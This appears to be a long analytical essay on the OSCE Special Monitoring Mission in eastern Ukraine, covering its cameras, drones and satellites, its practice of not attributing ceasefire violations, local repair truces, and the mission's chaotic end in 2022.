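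A camera could watch the same field all night for months, which no patrol could do, but it was fixed in place and could operate only where both sides had given security guarantees. By late 2020 the mission reportedly had 27 cameras, only four of them in non-government-controlled areas because the armed formations would not agree to more. That split is less well documented than the earlier totals. If it is right, the most continuous part of the mission's record came mainly from one side of the contact line.

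In October 2017 someone used a laser to blind the mission's camera at Stanytsia Luhanska. In a tweet, the mission blamed the armed formations in Luhansk. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) reports that snipers disabled other cameras. The cameras also needed mains electricity or a generator, and a repair crew that could reach them. Fog or heavy snow could block the view even when a camera was working.

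These failures affected the violation counts. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that cameras recorded up to 33 per cent of all ceasefire violations in 2020 and again in 2021. If cameras record a third of all violations and a fault disables the ones that record half of those, the count drops by a sixth even though the fighting has not changed. A reader unaware of the fault would think the front had become quieter. The mission tried to prevent this misreading by mentioning the faults in its reports. The OSCE's *Daily Report 274/2021* (2021), for example, notes in a footnote that the camera at the Maiorsk checkpoint was not working on 21 November and that weather had limited the view of some others.

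The mission had less success with acoustic sensors, microphones that detect gunfire and estimate its direction. Hug had hoped they could sometimes pinpoint where a shot came from. The sensors worked only close to the contact line, where they were as exposed as the cameras, and the mission had trouble installing two of them. Dando and his co-authors write that the mission stopped using the sensors in 2020. Giardullo and colleagues found too little about them in the mission's public reports to judge how well they had worked.

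### Satellite images

Satellites had an advantage over every other device because they could not be stopped at checkpoints. The mission began using satellite images in June 2015. The European Union paid for much of this support, in an arrangement worth nearly six million euros. Three agencies, including the EU Satellite Centre and the American company DigitalGlobe, provided the images and analysis. In 2017 the EU centre delivered 510 products, or about ten a week, covering subjects such as military equipment, training areas, railway stations and battle damage.

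Drawing on Hug's work, Friedrich and Mackiewicz describe satellite images as very useful for tracing how military positions crept forward. A trench dug between one month's image and the next is still there when the satellite returns, but a howitzer may have been moved. Most satellites record only a single moment as they pass over. Cloud blocks ordinary photographs, and radar images, which can show the ground through cloud, are slower and more expensive to obtain.

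Satellites also pass over at predictable times. Suppose a howitzer stands in the open for six hours a day, at hours that vary, and a satellite takes one clear picture daily. Each picture has a one in four chance of showing the gun, and over five days the chance of seeing it at least once is 76 per cent. If the commander knows when the satellite will pass and covers the gun for those few minutes, the chance falls to zero however long the mission keeps looking. Dando and colleagues report that the parties to the war were suspected of doing this.

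### From the sensor to the daily report

The mission reorganised to handle the data it collected. In 2015 and 2016 it set up an information management unit with image analysts, database staff and geographers. In 2018 it opened the Technical Monitoring Centre at its head office in Kyiv and converted some field monitor posts into technical monitor posts.

The cameras sent live pictures to the centre around the clock over the encrypted satellite link. An operator watched them and saved a clip of each violation, sometimes hundreds a day. Geographers mapped the events and worked out what each device could and could not have seen from its position. The centre shared the results with the teams in Donetsk and Luhansk, and staff at headquarters combined them with the patrols' notes in the daily report. Satellite images reached the patrols more slowly because requests for them went through headquarters.

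In the report of 10 December 2019, for example, monitors using small drones had found an excavator that was probably filling in a trench, Ukrainian soldiers digging, and anti-tank mines on both sides of the line. Cameras had recorded dozens of violations. The report separately listed more than a hundred that monitors had heard, with the type of weapon where they could identify it, so readers could judge the two kinds of evidence differently.

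The daily reports described what the devices had recorded, but the mission seldom released the pictures. The Chief Monitor decided whether to do so, on the advice of his deputies and political staff. In June 2019 the mission published a three-dimensional model of two villages, one on each side of the line, made from drone photographs. It showed that both sides had put heavy weapons and other military hardware close to people's homes. Giardullo and colleagues would have liked to see such models regularly, but concede that stitching hundreds of photographs together took too long for a mission that had to report every day.

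The mission had too few people to examine everything the devices produced. Governments had few specialists in drone imagery to lend, and the mission's pay did not attract others. Most people with that training were in the armed forces, and the mission could not take serving soldiers. Friedrich and Mackiewicz cite this as a reason to include military staff in a future mission. *Analysis for Peace*, a study of UN and OSCE field missions, finds that both organisations still lacked strong systems for analysing and sharing what they collected. In July 2019 the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly asked for drones and satellites to watch the Sea of Azov, where Russia had detained Ukrainian sailors. The mission would have needed more aircraft for this, and also analysts who knew ships.

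### What the devices added

In July–September 2019, the mission found weapons in breach of the withdrawal rules by these means:

| Means | Share of weapons found |
|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 44% |
| Patrols | 34% |
| Small drones | 14% |
| Satellite and other aerial images | 7% |
| Mid-range drones | 0.4% |

Drones of all sizes accounted for 58 per cent of the finds, and the few long-range ones found more than the patrols did. At roughly an eighth of the budget, the drones were good value if the aim was to find weapons, although patrols also did much other work. Without the long-range drones, the mission would have lost at most 44 per cent of its finds that quarter, and probably less, because patrols or satellites might have found some of the same weapons.

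The table does not show what share of the weapons each device missed. A drone that passes over a training ground full of tanks adds dozens of weapons to the count in a minute, while a single mortar in a cellar may go undetected for years. Patrols also continued to find large numbers of weapons. On 20 February 2021, the day after the jamming near Oleksandrivka, a patrol counted 21 multiple rocket launchers near Khrustalnyi, deep in the non-government-controlled part of Luhansk region.

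Devices mattered even more at night. In July 2016 the *New York Times* headlined an article on the mission "Keeping Bankers' Hours, European Observers Miss Most of Ukraine War". In one quarter of 2019 the mission recorded more than 50,000 ceasefire violations, some 60 per cent of them at night, mostly with technology. Daytime patrols alone would have missed a large part of these. At their Paris summit that December, the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Germany and France asked for monitoring around the clock, which only cameras and drones could safely provide.

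In *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, a 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Sarah Grand-Clément examines 18 technologies and concludes that they are generally less suited to verification (checking whether a side has kept a promise) than to monitoring (recording what is there). The mission's experience supports her conclusion, since no drone could make up for the baseline that the two sides never supplied. Images also could not show why a truck had stopped at a house, or whether the people in the house were soldiers or its owners.

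### Trucks on an unpaved road

The mission's best-known drone footage dates from August 2018. At night, a long-range drone filmed trucks entering and leaving Ukraine on a dirt road in the non-government-controlled part of Donetsk region, at a place on the Russian border with no crossing facilities. The mission published its report on 9 August and the next day put the film on YouTube, where it received more than 350,000 views. In October a drone again filmed vehicles on an unpaved road there, including a truck carrying an armoured personnel carrier.

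No other part of the OSCE's monitoring could have produced this evidence. Patrols did not go out at night and had orders to keep to paved roads. The separate OSCE mission at two Russian checkpoints could not see beyond them. A satellite might have shown tracks in the mud, but it would have captured a convoy crossing only by luck.

The film was strong evidence that military equipment was crossing the border where no official checked it, but weaker evidence of what the covered trucks carried or who had sent them. The camera was several kilometres away and could not show what was under the tarpaulins. Still, few people would have been able to drive armoured vehicles into Russia and back without using a border post.

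The discovery also depended on someone choosing to search that stretch of border that night. The armed formations held 409 km of the border. If a drone could watch 10 km for five hours a night, it would cover about 2.4 per cent of that length for half of a ten-hour night, and a convoy crossing at a random place and time would have roughly one chance in 80 of being filmed. Two sightings in two months would then suggest many more crossings, unless the mission already had reason to watch that road. Vehicle tracks on satellite pictures could have given it such a reason, so the films cannot be used to estimate the total traffic.

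### Which devices needed consent

The devices differed in how much they required from the forces on the ground.

| Device | What the mission needed first | How a hostile force could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Money and a supplier | Hide equipment, or move it between passes |
| Long-range drone | The Minsk exemption and a safe base | Jamming, missiles |
| Small drone | A patrol within 3 to 5 km | Turn back the patrol; rifle fire, jamming |
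| Camera | An agreed site, power, access for repairs | Lasers, gunfire, refusing repairs |
| Acoustic sensor | A site close to the line | Gunfire, refusing repairs |

The devices nearest the bottom of the table needed much the same permission as a patrol. A commander who would not let monitors into a village was unlikely to let them build a mast there. Small drones let a patrol see a few kilometres further, but the patrol still needed permission to get within range.

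The long-range drone was the real exception among the devices the mission controlled itself, because no local guard had to let it through. The guard's superiors could still bring it down. This was riskier for them than refusing a car, since firing a missile at an OSCE aircraft was harder to pass off as concern for the monitors' safety, and the drone sometimes filmed the attempt. The losses of 2018 and 2019 suggest that some commanders accepted that risk. Satellites needed no consent from anyone in Donetsk, but they found only 7 per cent of the weapons.

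The devices made the mission less dependent on individual checkpoints, but it still depended on the two armies. Russia had further leverage in Vienna, where both the mandate and the budget that paid for the drones needed its approval. If it disliked what the drones filmed, it could withhold that approval instead of shooting them down.

### Plans for another ceasefire

Proposals for monitoring a future ceasefire rely much more heavily on technology, mainly because the front is longer. In *Enabling Peace*, Kemp (2026) expects that monitors will have to cover a line of more than 1,000 km with a buffer zone 15 km wide. He wrote the paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) under the direction of Thomas Greminger, who chaired the OSCE's Permanent Council when it created the mission. The zone would cover at least 15,000 square kilometres, compared with about 960 for the Korean demilitarised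 zone, based on the dimensions in a GCSP (2026) brief.

Kemp proposes several layers of devices that make up for one another's weaknesses. Satellites and long-range drones would cover areas far behind the front, balloons on cables and cameras on masts would monitor fixed points, and patrols would carry small drones. Sensors around a weapons store would raise an alarm when anything left it, which could help with the verification that the earlier mission found difficult. He draws on a study by RAND, an American research institute, which concludes that no single technology suits the whole line but a combination could monitor it continuously.

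Using several monitoring devices helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a drone and a camera each have a 40 per cent chance of missing a tank, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it 16 per cent of the time. But if a snowstorm grounds the drone and blocks the camera's view, or a commander jams one and shoots the other, they fail together and the second device adds almost nothing. A mission would gain more from adding a device that works in snow and far from the guns than from adding another camera.

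Dando and colleagues think a mission could monitor fighting by measuring vibrations in the ground and low-frequency sound in the air. Two of them work at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that uses these methods to help monitor the ban on nuclear tests. In 2022, the same methods detected and located artillery and missile strikes in Ukraine almost as they happened. The instruments can be underground or hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, so a mission could place many of them on territory whose government wanted them there.

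The principle is simple. A vibration travels through rock at up to about 8 km a second, and sound through air at about 0.34. For an explosion 100 km away, the ground wave arrives after 12.5 seconds and the sound after 294. If *t* is the gap between the two in seconds, the distance in kilometres is

*t* / (1/0.34 − 1/8) ≈ 0.355 × *t*.

A gap of 282 seconds means the explosion was 100 km away. One instrument gives only a distance, so analysts combine readings from several to locate the explosion. Wind changes the speed of sound, and if it were 5 per cent slower than assumed, the formula would put the explosion more than 5 km too far away, which is enough to place it on the wrong side of a nearby front line. Monitoring networks correct for such errors and compare many stations, but they are still better at locating an explosion than at identifying who caused it.

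They would also miss small-arms fire, which made up much of what the OSCE mission counted. Of almost 94,000 violations in 2021, the mission attributed only 1,133 explosions, or 1.2 per cent, to rocket launchers, artillery, mortars and tanks. That may be less of a drawback than it seems. Verjee and Sticher criticise the temptation to follow every shot, and a network that detected heavy shells but not rifle fire would direct attention to the fire most likely to kill people in their homes. Monitors would also have to visit fewer craters to establish whether and when an attack took place.

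All of these proposals still need human monitors. The GCSP has outlined options with between 15,000 and 50,000 of them. Dando and colleagues doubt that governments would supply that many, given that the OSCE mission had about 700. Kemp hopes that technology can lower the number, but he wants people on the ground to talk to residents, negotiate access and repair the equipment. Residents who have lived for years under armed drones might also be frightened by a monitor's drone unless someone explained it to them. Citing later work by Verjee, Kemp warns that if evidence from machines becomes the standard of proof, the sides may dismiss violations that only a person witnessed.

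As Kemp says, the new plans still depend on the consent of both governments, and he wants the rules for drones over the buffer zone settled in advance. Hug asks in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology*, a 2024 book on the Ukrainian experience, whether people trust information from a machine more than information from a person. The answer may depend on who controls the machine. Kemp proposes a co-ordination centre that would give both sides equal access to its data, making it harder for either to claim that the monitors had invented something. But an army might not agree to cameras that showed its trenches to the enemy in real time. Delaying the pictures by a day would make them less useful for aiming guns, but also less useful to an officer trying to stop an exchange of fire that had just begun.

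## Reports that named no culprit, and whether the fighting responded

On many days the mission recorded hundreds of ceasefire violations. Its daily report gave their number, place and type without stating which side was responsible. Friedrich and Mackiewicz say this was because the OSCE had tasked the mission with monitoring and verification but not attribution. Hug defended the practice, arguing that it was not the mission's role to judge guilt because it had no mandate to draw conclusions from the facts it collected.

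The mandate did not forbid attribution. It told monitors to establish the facts of particular incidents, and which army fired a rocket is one of those facts. Yet the mission mostly did not report who was shooting. Verjee and Sticher attribute this partly to politics, since the mission needed Russia's approval to continue. The mission did assign responsibility for other acts. It published which side had turned its patrols away, said whose mines lay near a road, and blamed the armed formations for blinding a camera with a laser.

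### How far a reader could work out who had fired

The daily report of 30 November 2021 shows how much a careful reader could infer. Ukrinform's *OSCE records more than 300 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine* (2021) quotes the mission's count of 139 violations in Donetsk region. These included 90 explosions, 21 classed as outgoing and 69 as undetermined. Most of the violations occurred around places such as Kreminets and Oleksandrivka, two non-government-controlled villages south-west of the city of Donetsk.

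"Outgoing" meant that monitors thought a weapon was firing from the area, rather than a shell landing in it. If the armed formations held that area, they had almost certainly fired. But the report used the village of Kreminets only as a reference point, and listed the violations as north-east, north-west and south-west of it. Close to the front, a field a few kilometres from a village held by one side may be held by the other. Readers therefore needed an accurate map of the positions and an exact location to look up on it, and monitors working by ear could not always give that location. The patrol in Avdiivka in August 2016, for example, could say only that the explosions it heard were 3 to 5 km away.

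Readers could learn much less from the 69 undetermined explosions, 77 per cent of the total. An undetermined explosion near Kreminets could have been the armed formations firing a gun or a Ukrainian shell hitting them, so either side could have been responsible. The proportion was the same on 18 November, when the mission classed 115 of 150 explosions in the region as undetermined, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE records over 660 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine on Nov 18* (2021). The rest were 29 outgoing rounds, five impacts and one airburst.

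Even when readers could tell who had fired a round, someone else might have started the exchange, since the patrol could have missed an earlier shot. In an interview cited by Härtel and colleagues, Hug said that both sides were violating the ceasefire, regardless of who provoked the situation.

Some entries made it easier to infer who had fired. In its report of 21 December 2021, the OSCE (2021) recorded small-arms fire at two of the mission's small drones, one near government-controlled Talakivka and the other near non-government-controlled Vesele. Small arms have a short range, so a reader could reasonably blame Ukrainian troops for the first and the armed formations for the second.

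The mission came closest to naming a culprit in its reports on forbidden weapons. Each side kept its heavy weapons on territory it controlled, so a weapon's location indicated whose it was. Of the 3,818 weapons the mission found in breach of the withdrawal lines in 2018, it counted 43 per cent on the government side and 57 per cent on the non-government side. The non-government share was 87 per cent in 2020, but the armed formations had not necessarily become worse offenders. The mission did not resume its long-range drone flights until late March 2018, and more flights over closed areas would have found more weapons there.

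Other people drew the conclusions the mission left out. Härtel and colleagues mention that InformNapalm, the Ukrainian volunteer group, had its own experts interpret data and pictures from the mission's reports. So the public did get attribution, but often from people who supported one side and had not been on the patrols.

### One standard or equal blame

The mission described its reporting as impartial, which can mean either applying the same standard to both sides or appearing to blame them equally. The two lead to the same report only if both sides behave equally badly. If one army commits 80 of 100 violations, monitors who apply the same standard will report a split of 80 to 20, which they would have to hide to look balanced.

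When the mission published figures by side, it did not adjust them to make the sides look equal. It reported the 43 to 57 split in weapons and attributed more than nine in ten of the restrictions on its movement in 2020 to the armed formations. But it broke down violations by region, not by side. On 21 December it reported 354 in Donetsk region and 229 in Luhansk region. A reader with no other information would probably assume that both sides had contributed about equally, though the mission had not said so.

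Härtel and his co-authors write that this neutral wording repeatedly caused public discontent in Ukraine. They also report other Ukrainian criticisms. Maria Zolkina, the analyst who later spoke to Panchenko, called the mission an "arbitrator" that was powerless to influence the aggressor. Some critics thought it too small for a conflict zone of more than 17,000 square kilometres. Others complained that it could not properly record weapons arriving from Russia, and Kyiv wanted a stronger mandate that would let observers intervene on the spot.

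Naming the culprits would have answered the complaint about wording, but it would not have made the mission larger or opened the border to its monitors. Not all Ukrainian assessments were negative. Mykhailo Pashkov, of the Razumkov Centre in Kyiv, thought the mission could not solve the conflict, but that its reports mattered and its presence helped deter the armed formations from shooting.

### Whether silence bought access

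There is a general argument against monitors assigning blame. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) summarises four workshops with more than 200 participants, including officials, researchers and parties to conflicts. It explains that monitors do not punish anyone because their own safety, and that of the people who talk to them, often depends on seeming neutral. It also warns that a focus on punishment can make armed groups defensive and less committed to the ceasefire.

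In the arrangement they describe, however, monitors report incidents to a separate body, which decides whether each one is a violation and how to respond. The mission had no such body, because the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination never worked as one. So when the monitors declined to say who was responsible, nobody else took on that job.

*More than Counting Ceasefire Violations* (Mackiewicz, 2019) provides the best evidence that criticism could lead to the mission losing access. Mackiewicz worked for the mission in 2016 and 2017 and later co-wrote the Berlin policy brief with Friedrich. Until autumn 2015, monitors regularly visited hospitals, schools and courts on both sides of the contact line. They used these visits for reports on formerly state-financed institutions and on access to justice in non-government-controlled areas. The reports were partly critical of the institutions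 there, whose leaders then forbade them any interaction with the mission. Monitors could no longer make regular visits to hospitals and morgues, and this had not changed when Mackiewicz wrote.

His account of why this happened rests on an interview with one former staff member, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the loss was serious. Monitors needed hospitals to confirm casualties, and Mackiewicz says that media on both sides regularly reported casualties that had never occurred. Still, the armed formations let the mission stay and patrol elsewhere after closing off the places that had produced the unwelcome findings.

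The armed formations' reaction to the mission's reports on obstruction also suggests that they could tolerate some blame. For years the mission published figures showing that the formations were responsible for most of the refusals, and they kept letting many patrols through. An accusation of closing a road is milder than one of shelling a village, though. Guards still turned many patrols away when the mission did not say who was shooting, so withholding blame did not secure full access.

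Verjee and Sticher think that the failure to attribute violations mostly helped the violators. They call it a fundamental weakness because it made it harder for other governments to impose consequences and easier for them to criticise selectively. Western states mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukrainian violations. Verjee and Sticher argue that criticism from a violator's own supporters would have carried more weight, but it was rare.

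Friedrich and Mackiewicz describe the same problem in the negotiations. Russia repeatedly brought up particular ceasefire violations, even in calls between heads of state, to portray Ukraine as the side not complying. A published breakdown by side would have helped Ukraine reply, but Russia could still have picked examples, and it could have attacked any attribution that proved wrong. If the mission had named a culprit for 1,000 incidents and been right 95 per cent of the time, it would have made 50 false accusations.

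Attributing only the most serious incidents would have reduced that risk. In 2021 the mission recorded more than 250 violations a day, but it linked only 1,133 explosions to heavy weapons all year, or about three a day. That was few enough for monitors to examine many of the craters and check their findings before naming anyone.

### What a violation count measured

The mission's counting method gave a rifle shot the same weight as an artillery shell. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) quotes a breakdown for roughly the first year after the sides strengthened the ceasefire in July 2020:

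| Type of violation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts and shots | 25,005 | 51% |
| Explosions | 13,975 | 29% |
| Projectiles in flight | 9,316 | 19% |
| Muzzle flashes | 265 | 0.5% |
| Illumination flares | 188 | 0.4% |

A day with more ceasefire violations can be less dangerous than a day with fewer. On 15 April 2021, monitors near the Donetsk Filtration Station, a waterworks on the contact line, recorded 1,536 violations. According to the OSCE's *SMM Facilitation of Repair and Maintenance of Civilian Infrastructure* (2021), 1,528 of these were shots and bursts from what was probably a live-fire exercise, and only two were explosions. On 21 December, the mission reported 229 violations in Luhansk region, of which 219 were explosions. The December fighting was almost certainly more dangerous, although the April count was nearly seven times as high.

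Under these categories, monitors could also count one event more than once. A camera facing a mortar might record the muzzle flash, the projectile in flight and the explosion, which would count as three violations unless an analyst matched them up. Two patrols could also report the same explosion. If there are 100 explosions and each patrol independently hears 60, they will have 36 in common. Adding their reports gives 120 explosions, which is too many, but removing the duplicates gives 84, which is too few.

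Analysts who keep track of the duplicates can estimate how many explosions both patrols missed. In this example, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is the true number. With real patrols, the estimate would probably be too low, because both are more likely to hear a loud explosion. Outsiders could not make this estimate if a mission published only its total count.

Coverage also affected the totals, since a camera failure or a closed road could lower the count without any change in the fighting. The number of violations varied so much from day to day that short comparisons meant little. The OSCE (2021) reported 842 violations in Donetsk region on 11 December, down from 1,463 in the previous period. Another OSCE report (2021) put the daily figure at ten by 31 December. Hug once read too much into such changes. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission speaks with 'cautious hope' about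 possible end to conflict* reports that he saw grounds for hope in a 35 per cent drop in one week compared with the previous four, but the war continued.

### The totals from 2016 to 2021

Over longer periods the figures are more informative. Friedrich and Mackiewicz put the total for 2016–2021 at more than 1.5 million.

| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about the same as in 2018 |
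| 2017 | 401,336 |
| 2018 | 312,554 |
| 2019 and 2020 together | about 380,000 or more |
| 2021 | almost 94,000 |

The combined figure for 2019 and 2020 is the six-year total minus the figures for the other four years. Most of those violations came before 27 July 2020, when the new measures to strengthen the ceasefire took effect. The Trilateral Contact Group had agreed to them five days earlier.

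The OSCE's other totals suggest that recorded violations fell by roughly 80 per cent, from about 670 a day in the nearly 13 months before the new measures to about 130 a day in the year or so afterwards. The mission recorded about 333,000 violations from July 2019 to October 2021, of which 48,749 came between the start of the measures and early August 2021. At the September rate of about 250 a day, the remaining weeks to the end of October would add some 21,000. That leaves about 263,000 for the period before the measures.

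Fewer patrols cannot explain all of the drop in recorded violations. The mission cut its patrols in non-government-controlled parts of Donetsk region by 43 per cent between the first and second halves of 2020, but its cameras kept recording, and violations fell much more steeply than patrols did.

Violations gradually increased again from January 2021, averaging about 257 a day for the year. According to Ukrinform, Ambassador Kinnunen, the OSCE's special representative, said on 22 December that the daily average that month was about five times as high as in December 2020. Even so, 2021 was much quieter than 2017.

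Civilian casualties give a rough check on the long-term trend. Mackiewicz cites 442 confirmed by the mission for 2016, including 88 deaths, and UATV gives 91 for 2021. That is a fall of 79 per cent, while ceasefire violations fell by about 70 per cent. The two need not fall together, because mines caused some of the casualties and monitors could not confirm every casualty, but both declines suggest that the war had become less intense.

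### What the monitors can take credit for

The mission had roughly the same number of monitors in 2017 as in 2021, so their presence alone cannot explain why the fighting diminished. Orders from above better explain the sudden drop in July 2020, since Hug had already seen the whole line fall quiet within an hour when the sides agreed to stop. One of Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees similarly said that Russia often stepped up military activity before meetings of the Contact Group.

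The monitors may still have kept the violence from being worse. Härtel and colleagues think their presence most probably prevented atrocities and escalation, because the armed men knew someone was watching. This is plausible, especially for crimes that take time and leave witnesses. But Härtel and colleagues do not identify a specific attack that someone called off because of the monitors, and such a case would be hard for anyone to find.

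Comparisons with other wars do not settle the question either. Buchanan and colleagues report that monitored ceasefires last significantly longer than unmonitored ones. They also say that monitoring normally requires parties who want to keep the ceasefire, and such parties would probably keep it longer even without monitors. The Donbas was an unfavourable case, since neither side kept the general ceasefire for long. Buchanan and colleagues use the mission as their main example of "conflict containment", in which reports help stop a war from spreading or getting worse but are not enough to end it.

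A more modest benefit of the mission was an independent record of events. In April 2025 Russia declared a 30-hour Easter ceasefire in its full-scale war against Ukraine, with no agreed terms or international monitors. Each side accused the other of breaking it, according to Swissinfo's *No peace without oversight*. The OSCE mission could not prevent such accusations while it operated, but governments could check them against its reports instead of relying on the two armies' claims.

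### Local truces for water and electricity

The clearest evidence that the mission directly affected the fighting comes from local truces for repairs, called windows of silence. The pipes, pumping stations and power lines near the front were often decades old, and shelling damaged many of them. When a utility company needed to send a repair crew, it asked both sides for security guarantees, which the OSCE describes as commitments not to fire at a specific place during a specific period.

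The mission helped to arrange the guarantees through the officers of the Joint Centre. After the Russian officers left, it dealt with the Ukrainian officers and, on the other side, with the armed formations at the local level. Once the guarantees were in place, it sent "mirror patrols", one on each side of the contact line, to watch while the engineers worked. In January 2017, for example, a crew working under such guarantees repaired a pipeline that supplied water to more than 200,000 people in Luhansk region.

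Between July 2019 and October 2021 the mission monitored 3,125 windows at 278 sites and recorded about 7,900 violations during them, an average of two to three per window. These were only 2.4 per cent of all violations in that period, but the percentage is hard to interpret because each window covered a small area for a short time. The number of repairs is better evidence, because engineers could not have worked safely without a pause in the shooting. The two armies barely spoke to each other, so they needed someone to pass on requests for a pause and report whether both had complied.

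The windows were less successful at some sites. The Donetsk Filtration Station supplied water to 380,000 people on both sides, and its workers crossed a dangerous area every day. The mission recorded some 40,000 violations within 5 km of it in the same 28 months, about 12 per cent of the total for the front. On 3 April 2021, monitors noted 11 explosions and eight bursts of heavy-machine-gun fire while the workers were travelling. In Luhansk region, gunfire or shelling injured a worker during a repair in July 2020.

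Local truces also depended on the state of the wider ceasefire. Excluding the filtration station, the mission recorded an average of 114 violations a week during repairs from January to late July 2020. Under the new measures this fell to about three a week for the rest of the year, then rose to 27 a week in 2021. There were also fewer windows in 2021, about 18 a week compared with 30 in 2020, so violations per window rose about fifteenfold, assuming the 2020 windows were spread evenly over the year.

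There were fewer windows because the sides had begun to bargain over them. From February 2021 they delayed, refused or cancelled guarantees, and between 20 and 90 requests were awaiting approval at any given time. In April they took the issue to the Contact Group, where participants made guarantees conditional on other concessions. Luhansk region was affected most, with 162 windows between January and October, down from 708 in the same months of 2020. Local commanders no longer had the final say on whether the engineers could work, though some might still have been willing to let them.

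### A violation without a price

A side that fired during a repair often suffered for it immediately, because the crew stopped work and that side's own civilians might lose their water too. Breaking the general ceasefire carried no comparable penalty, so Verjee, in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, wanted consequences agreed in advance. Buchanan and colleagues argue more generally that information changes a party's behaviour only if it leads to political, economic or reputational harm that outweighs what the party gains by breaking the ceasefire. They cite South Sudan as another case in which monitors seem to have had little effect because even serious violations brought no meaningful consequences.

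The argument can be put as a simple product. Let *r* be the chance that monitors record a violation, *a* the chance that they then name the side responsible, and *c* the cost to that side when they do. The expected cost of a violation is

*r* × *a* × *c*.

More patrols and drones increase *r*, and attribution increases *a*, but if *c* is zero, the result is zero whatever the other two are. This is why Friedrich and Mackiewicz emphasise penalties so much. Verjee and Sticher emphasise attribution, which could by itself raise *c* above zero if a government cares about its reputation or its supporters' opinion. Friedrich and Mackiewicz agree that naming the culprit might have forced some accountability on Russia.

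The usual objection to attribution is that it would have ended the mission's access. In the formula, a higher *a* might have meant a lower *r*. Suppose the mission records 60 per cent of violations and names the culprit in 20 per cent of those cases, or 12 per cent of all violations. If it starts naming the culprit in 80 per cent of recorded cases, and angry commanders then close so many roads that it records only 20 per cent of violations, it names the culprit in 16 per cent of all violations. Attribution would still deter violations slightly better, though the mission would see far less and arrange fewer repairs. If the commanders expelled the mission, it could no longer deter violations or arrange repairs.

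Nobody can say which of these would have happened in the Donbas. The closure of hospitals and courts in 2015 suggests that the armed formations would have restricted the mission further. Expulsion seems less likely while Moscow found the mission useful, but Russia could also have ended it by refusing to renew the mandate. Since naming a culprit would have triggered no agreed penalty, the mission would have taken that risk mainly to put reputational pressure on a government that denied taking part in the war.

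Attaching penalties to the mission's counts would have created other problems. If sanctions had started automatically above a certain number of violations, the firing exercise near the filtration station could have done more to trigger them than a day of heavy shelling. A side could also have blocked patrols to keep its recorded violations below the threshold. Penalties would work better with a short list of serious violations and a rule for what happens when monitors cannot reach a site.

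Besides public attribution, Verjee and Sticher propose that any new mission include a joint commission in which the two armies would deal with minor violations directly. Sticher told Swissinfo that both sides have to accept the definition of a violation and the response to it. Russia would therefore have to agree in advance to a procedure under which it could be found at fault.

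## How the mission ended and what happened to its local staff

Russia had agreed to renew the mission's mandate every year since 2015, but on 31 March 2022 it refused. The international monitors had already left Ukraine, while many of their Ukrainian colleagues remained. In April the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk arrested several of these colleagues, three of whom were still in prison at the end of 2026.

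### The last weeks before the invasion

At the start of February 2022 the mission had more than 1,300 staff, including 689 monitors. AFP's *OSCE’s ‘chaotic’ Ukraine evacuation put staff at risk*, which draws on a confidential OSCE report from September 2022, says some states had pressed for withdrawal plans since late autumn 2021. Other states, the Chair and the Secretariat wanted to keep the mission and even reinforce it.

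On 13 February the OSCE announced that some states had decided to withdraw their monitors within days. It could not stop them, because governments can recall staff they lend. Three days later, Panchenko reported that the United States, Britain, Canada, Denmark and Albania had withdrawn their monitors, while the Netherlands had moved its own to areas under Kyiv's control. The mission's leaders had not been consulted. The mission lost its American contingent, which had been the largest in 2017.

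On 15 February the Russian parliament asked Vladimir Putin to recognise Donetsk and Luhansk as independent republics, and he did so on 21 February. Evgen Magda, a Ukrainian analyst, had warned Panchenko that once Moscow recognised them, it would tell anyone who wanted the monitors to return that they had to negotiate with Donetsk and Luhansk, which Kyiv could not accept.

The mission was still reporting ceasefire violations on 23 February, the day before the full-scale invasion began. Its report that day recorded 1,420 explosions in a single day, more than five times the 2021 daily average for ceasefire violations of all kinds.

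### An evacuation without a plan

On 24 February Secretary General Helga Schmid decided to evacuate all the mission's international members "temporarily". According to DW's *OSCE could fulfill potential after Ukraine war* (2022), local employees were to relocate instead. For most, that meant moving elsewhere in a country under attack, while those in Donetsk or Luhansk would have had to cross the front.

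International staff left much faster than national staff. On 6 March, the OSCE (2022) reported that all international staff had left except the Chief Monitor and his senior managers. National staff from Kramatorsk and Sievierodonetsk were still travelling. It was still too dangerous for those in Mariupol to leave, and shelling had reportedly damaged the mission's premises there. Maryna Fenina, a Ukrainian staff member, had died on 1 March in the Russian assault on Kharkiv, her home town.

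The internal report seen by AFP found that the mission had no up-to-date evacuation plan and no standing assessment of the risks to its staff. About a month before the invasion, someone had ordered staff to "destroy preparatory work done for the evacuation" and stop planning, to avoid causing panic in Ukraine. AFP does not say who gave the order.

The worry about a leak was understandable. A leaked plan would have made it look as though the OSCE expected a war, and governments that wanted to leave could have used it as a justification. The report acknowledges that the mission could hardly prepare for the worst without exposing itself politically. But a few security officers could have worked on a plan in private, and destroying the existing work left the mission with nothing to work from.

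The hurried departure also put people at risk because the mission left records behind. According to the report, a number of "vital and sensitive records" stayed in Ukraine, and the OSCE was very worried that they could lead to the persecution of national staff. A personnel file or an interpreter's patrol notes could give an investigator names, addresses and evidence of what a local employee had seen. AFP does not say which records these were or whether anyone used them in the later trials.

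### Russia's refusal to renew the mandate

In February a diplomat told Panchenko that the mandate would probably be extended. *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions* (Wittkowsky 2022) records that six weeks later Russia objected and the Permanent Council could not extend the mandate. The mission stopped its operations, kept some staff for administrative work, and then closed.

The mission had an annual mandate that expired unless all 57 states agreed to renew it, so Russia, or any other state, could end the mission by withholding its agreement. If the council had created the mission without an end date, closing it would have required a new decision by consensus, which Ukraine or the United States could have blocked.

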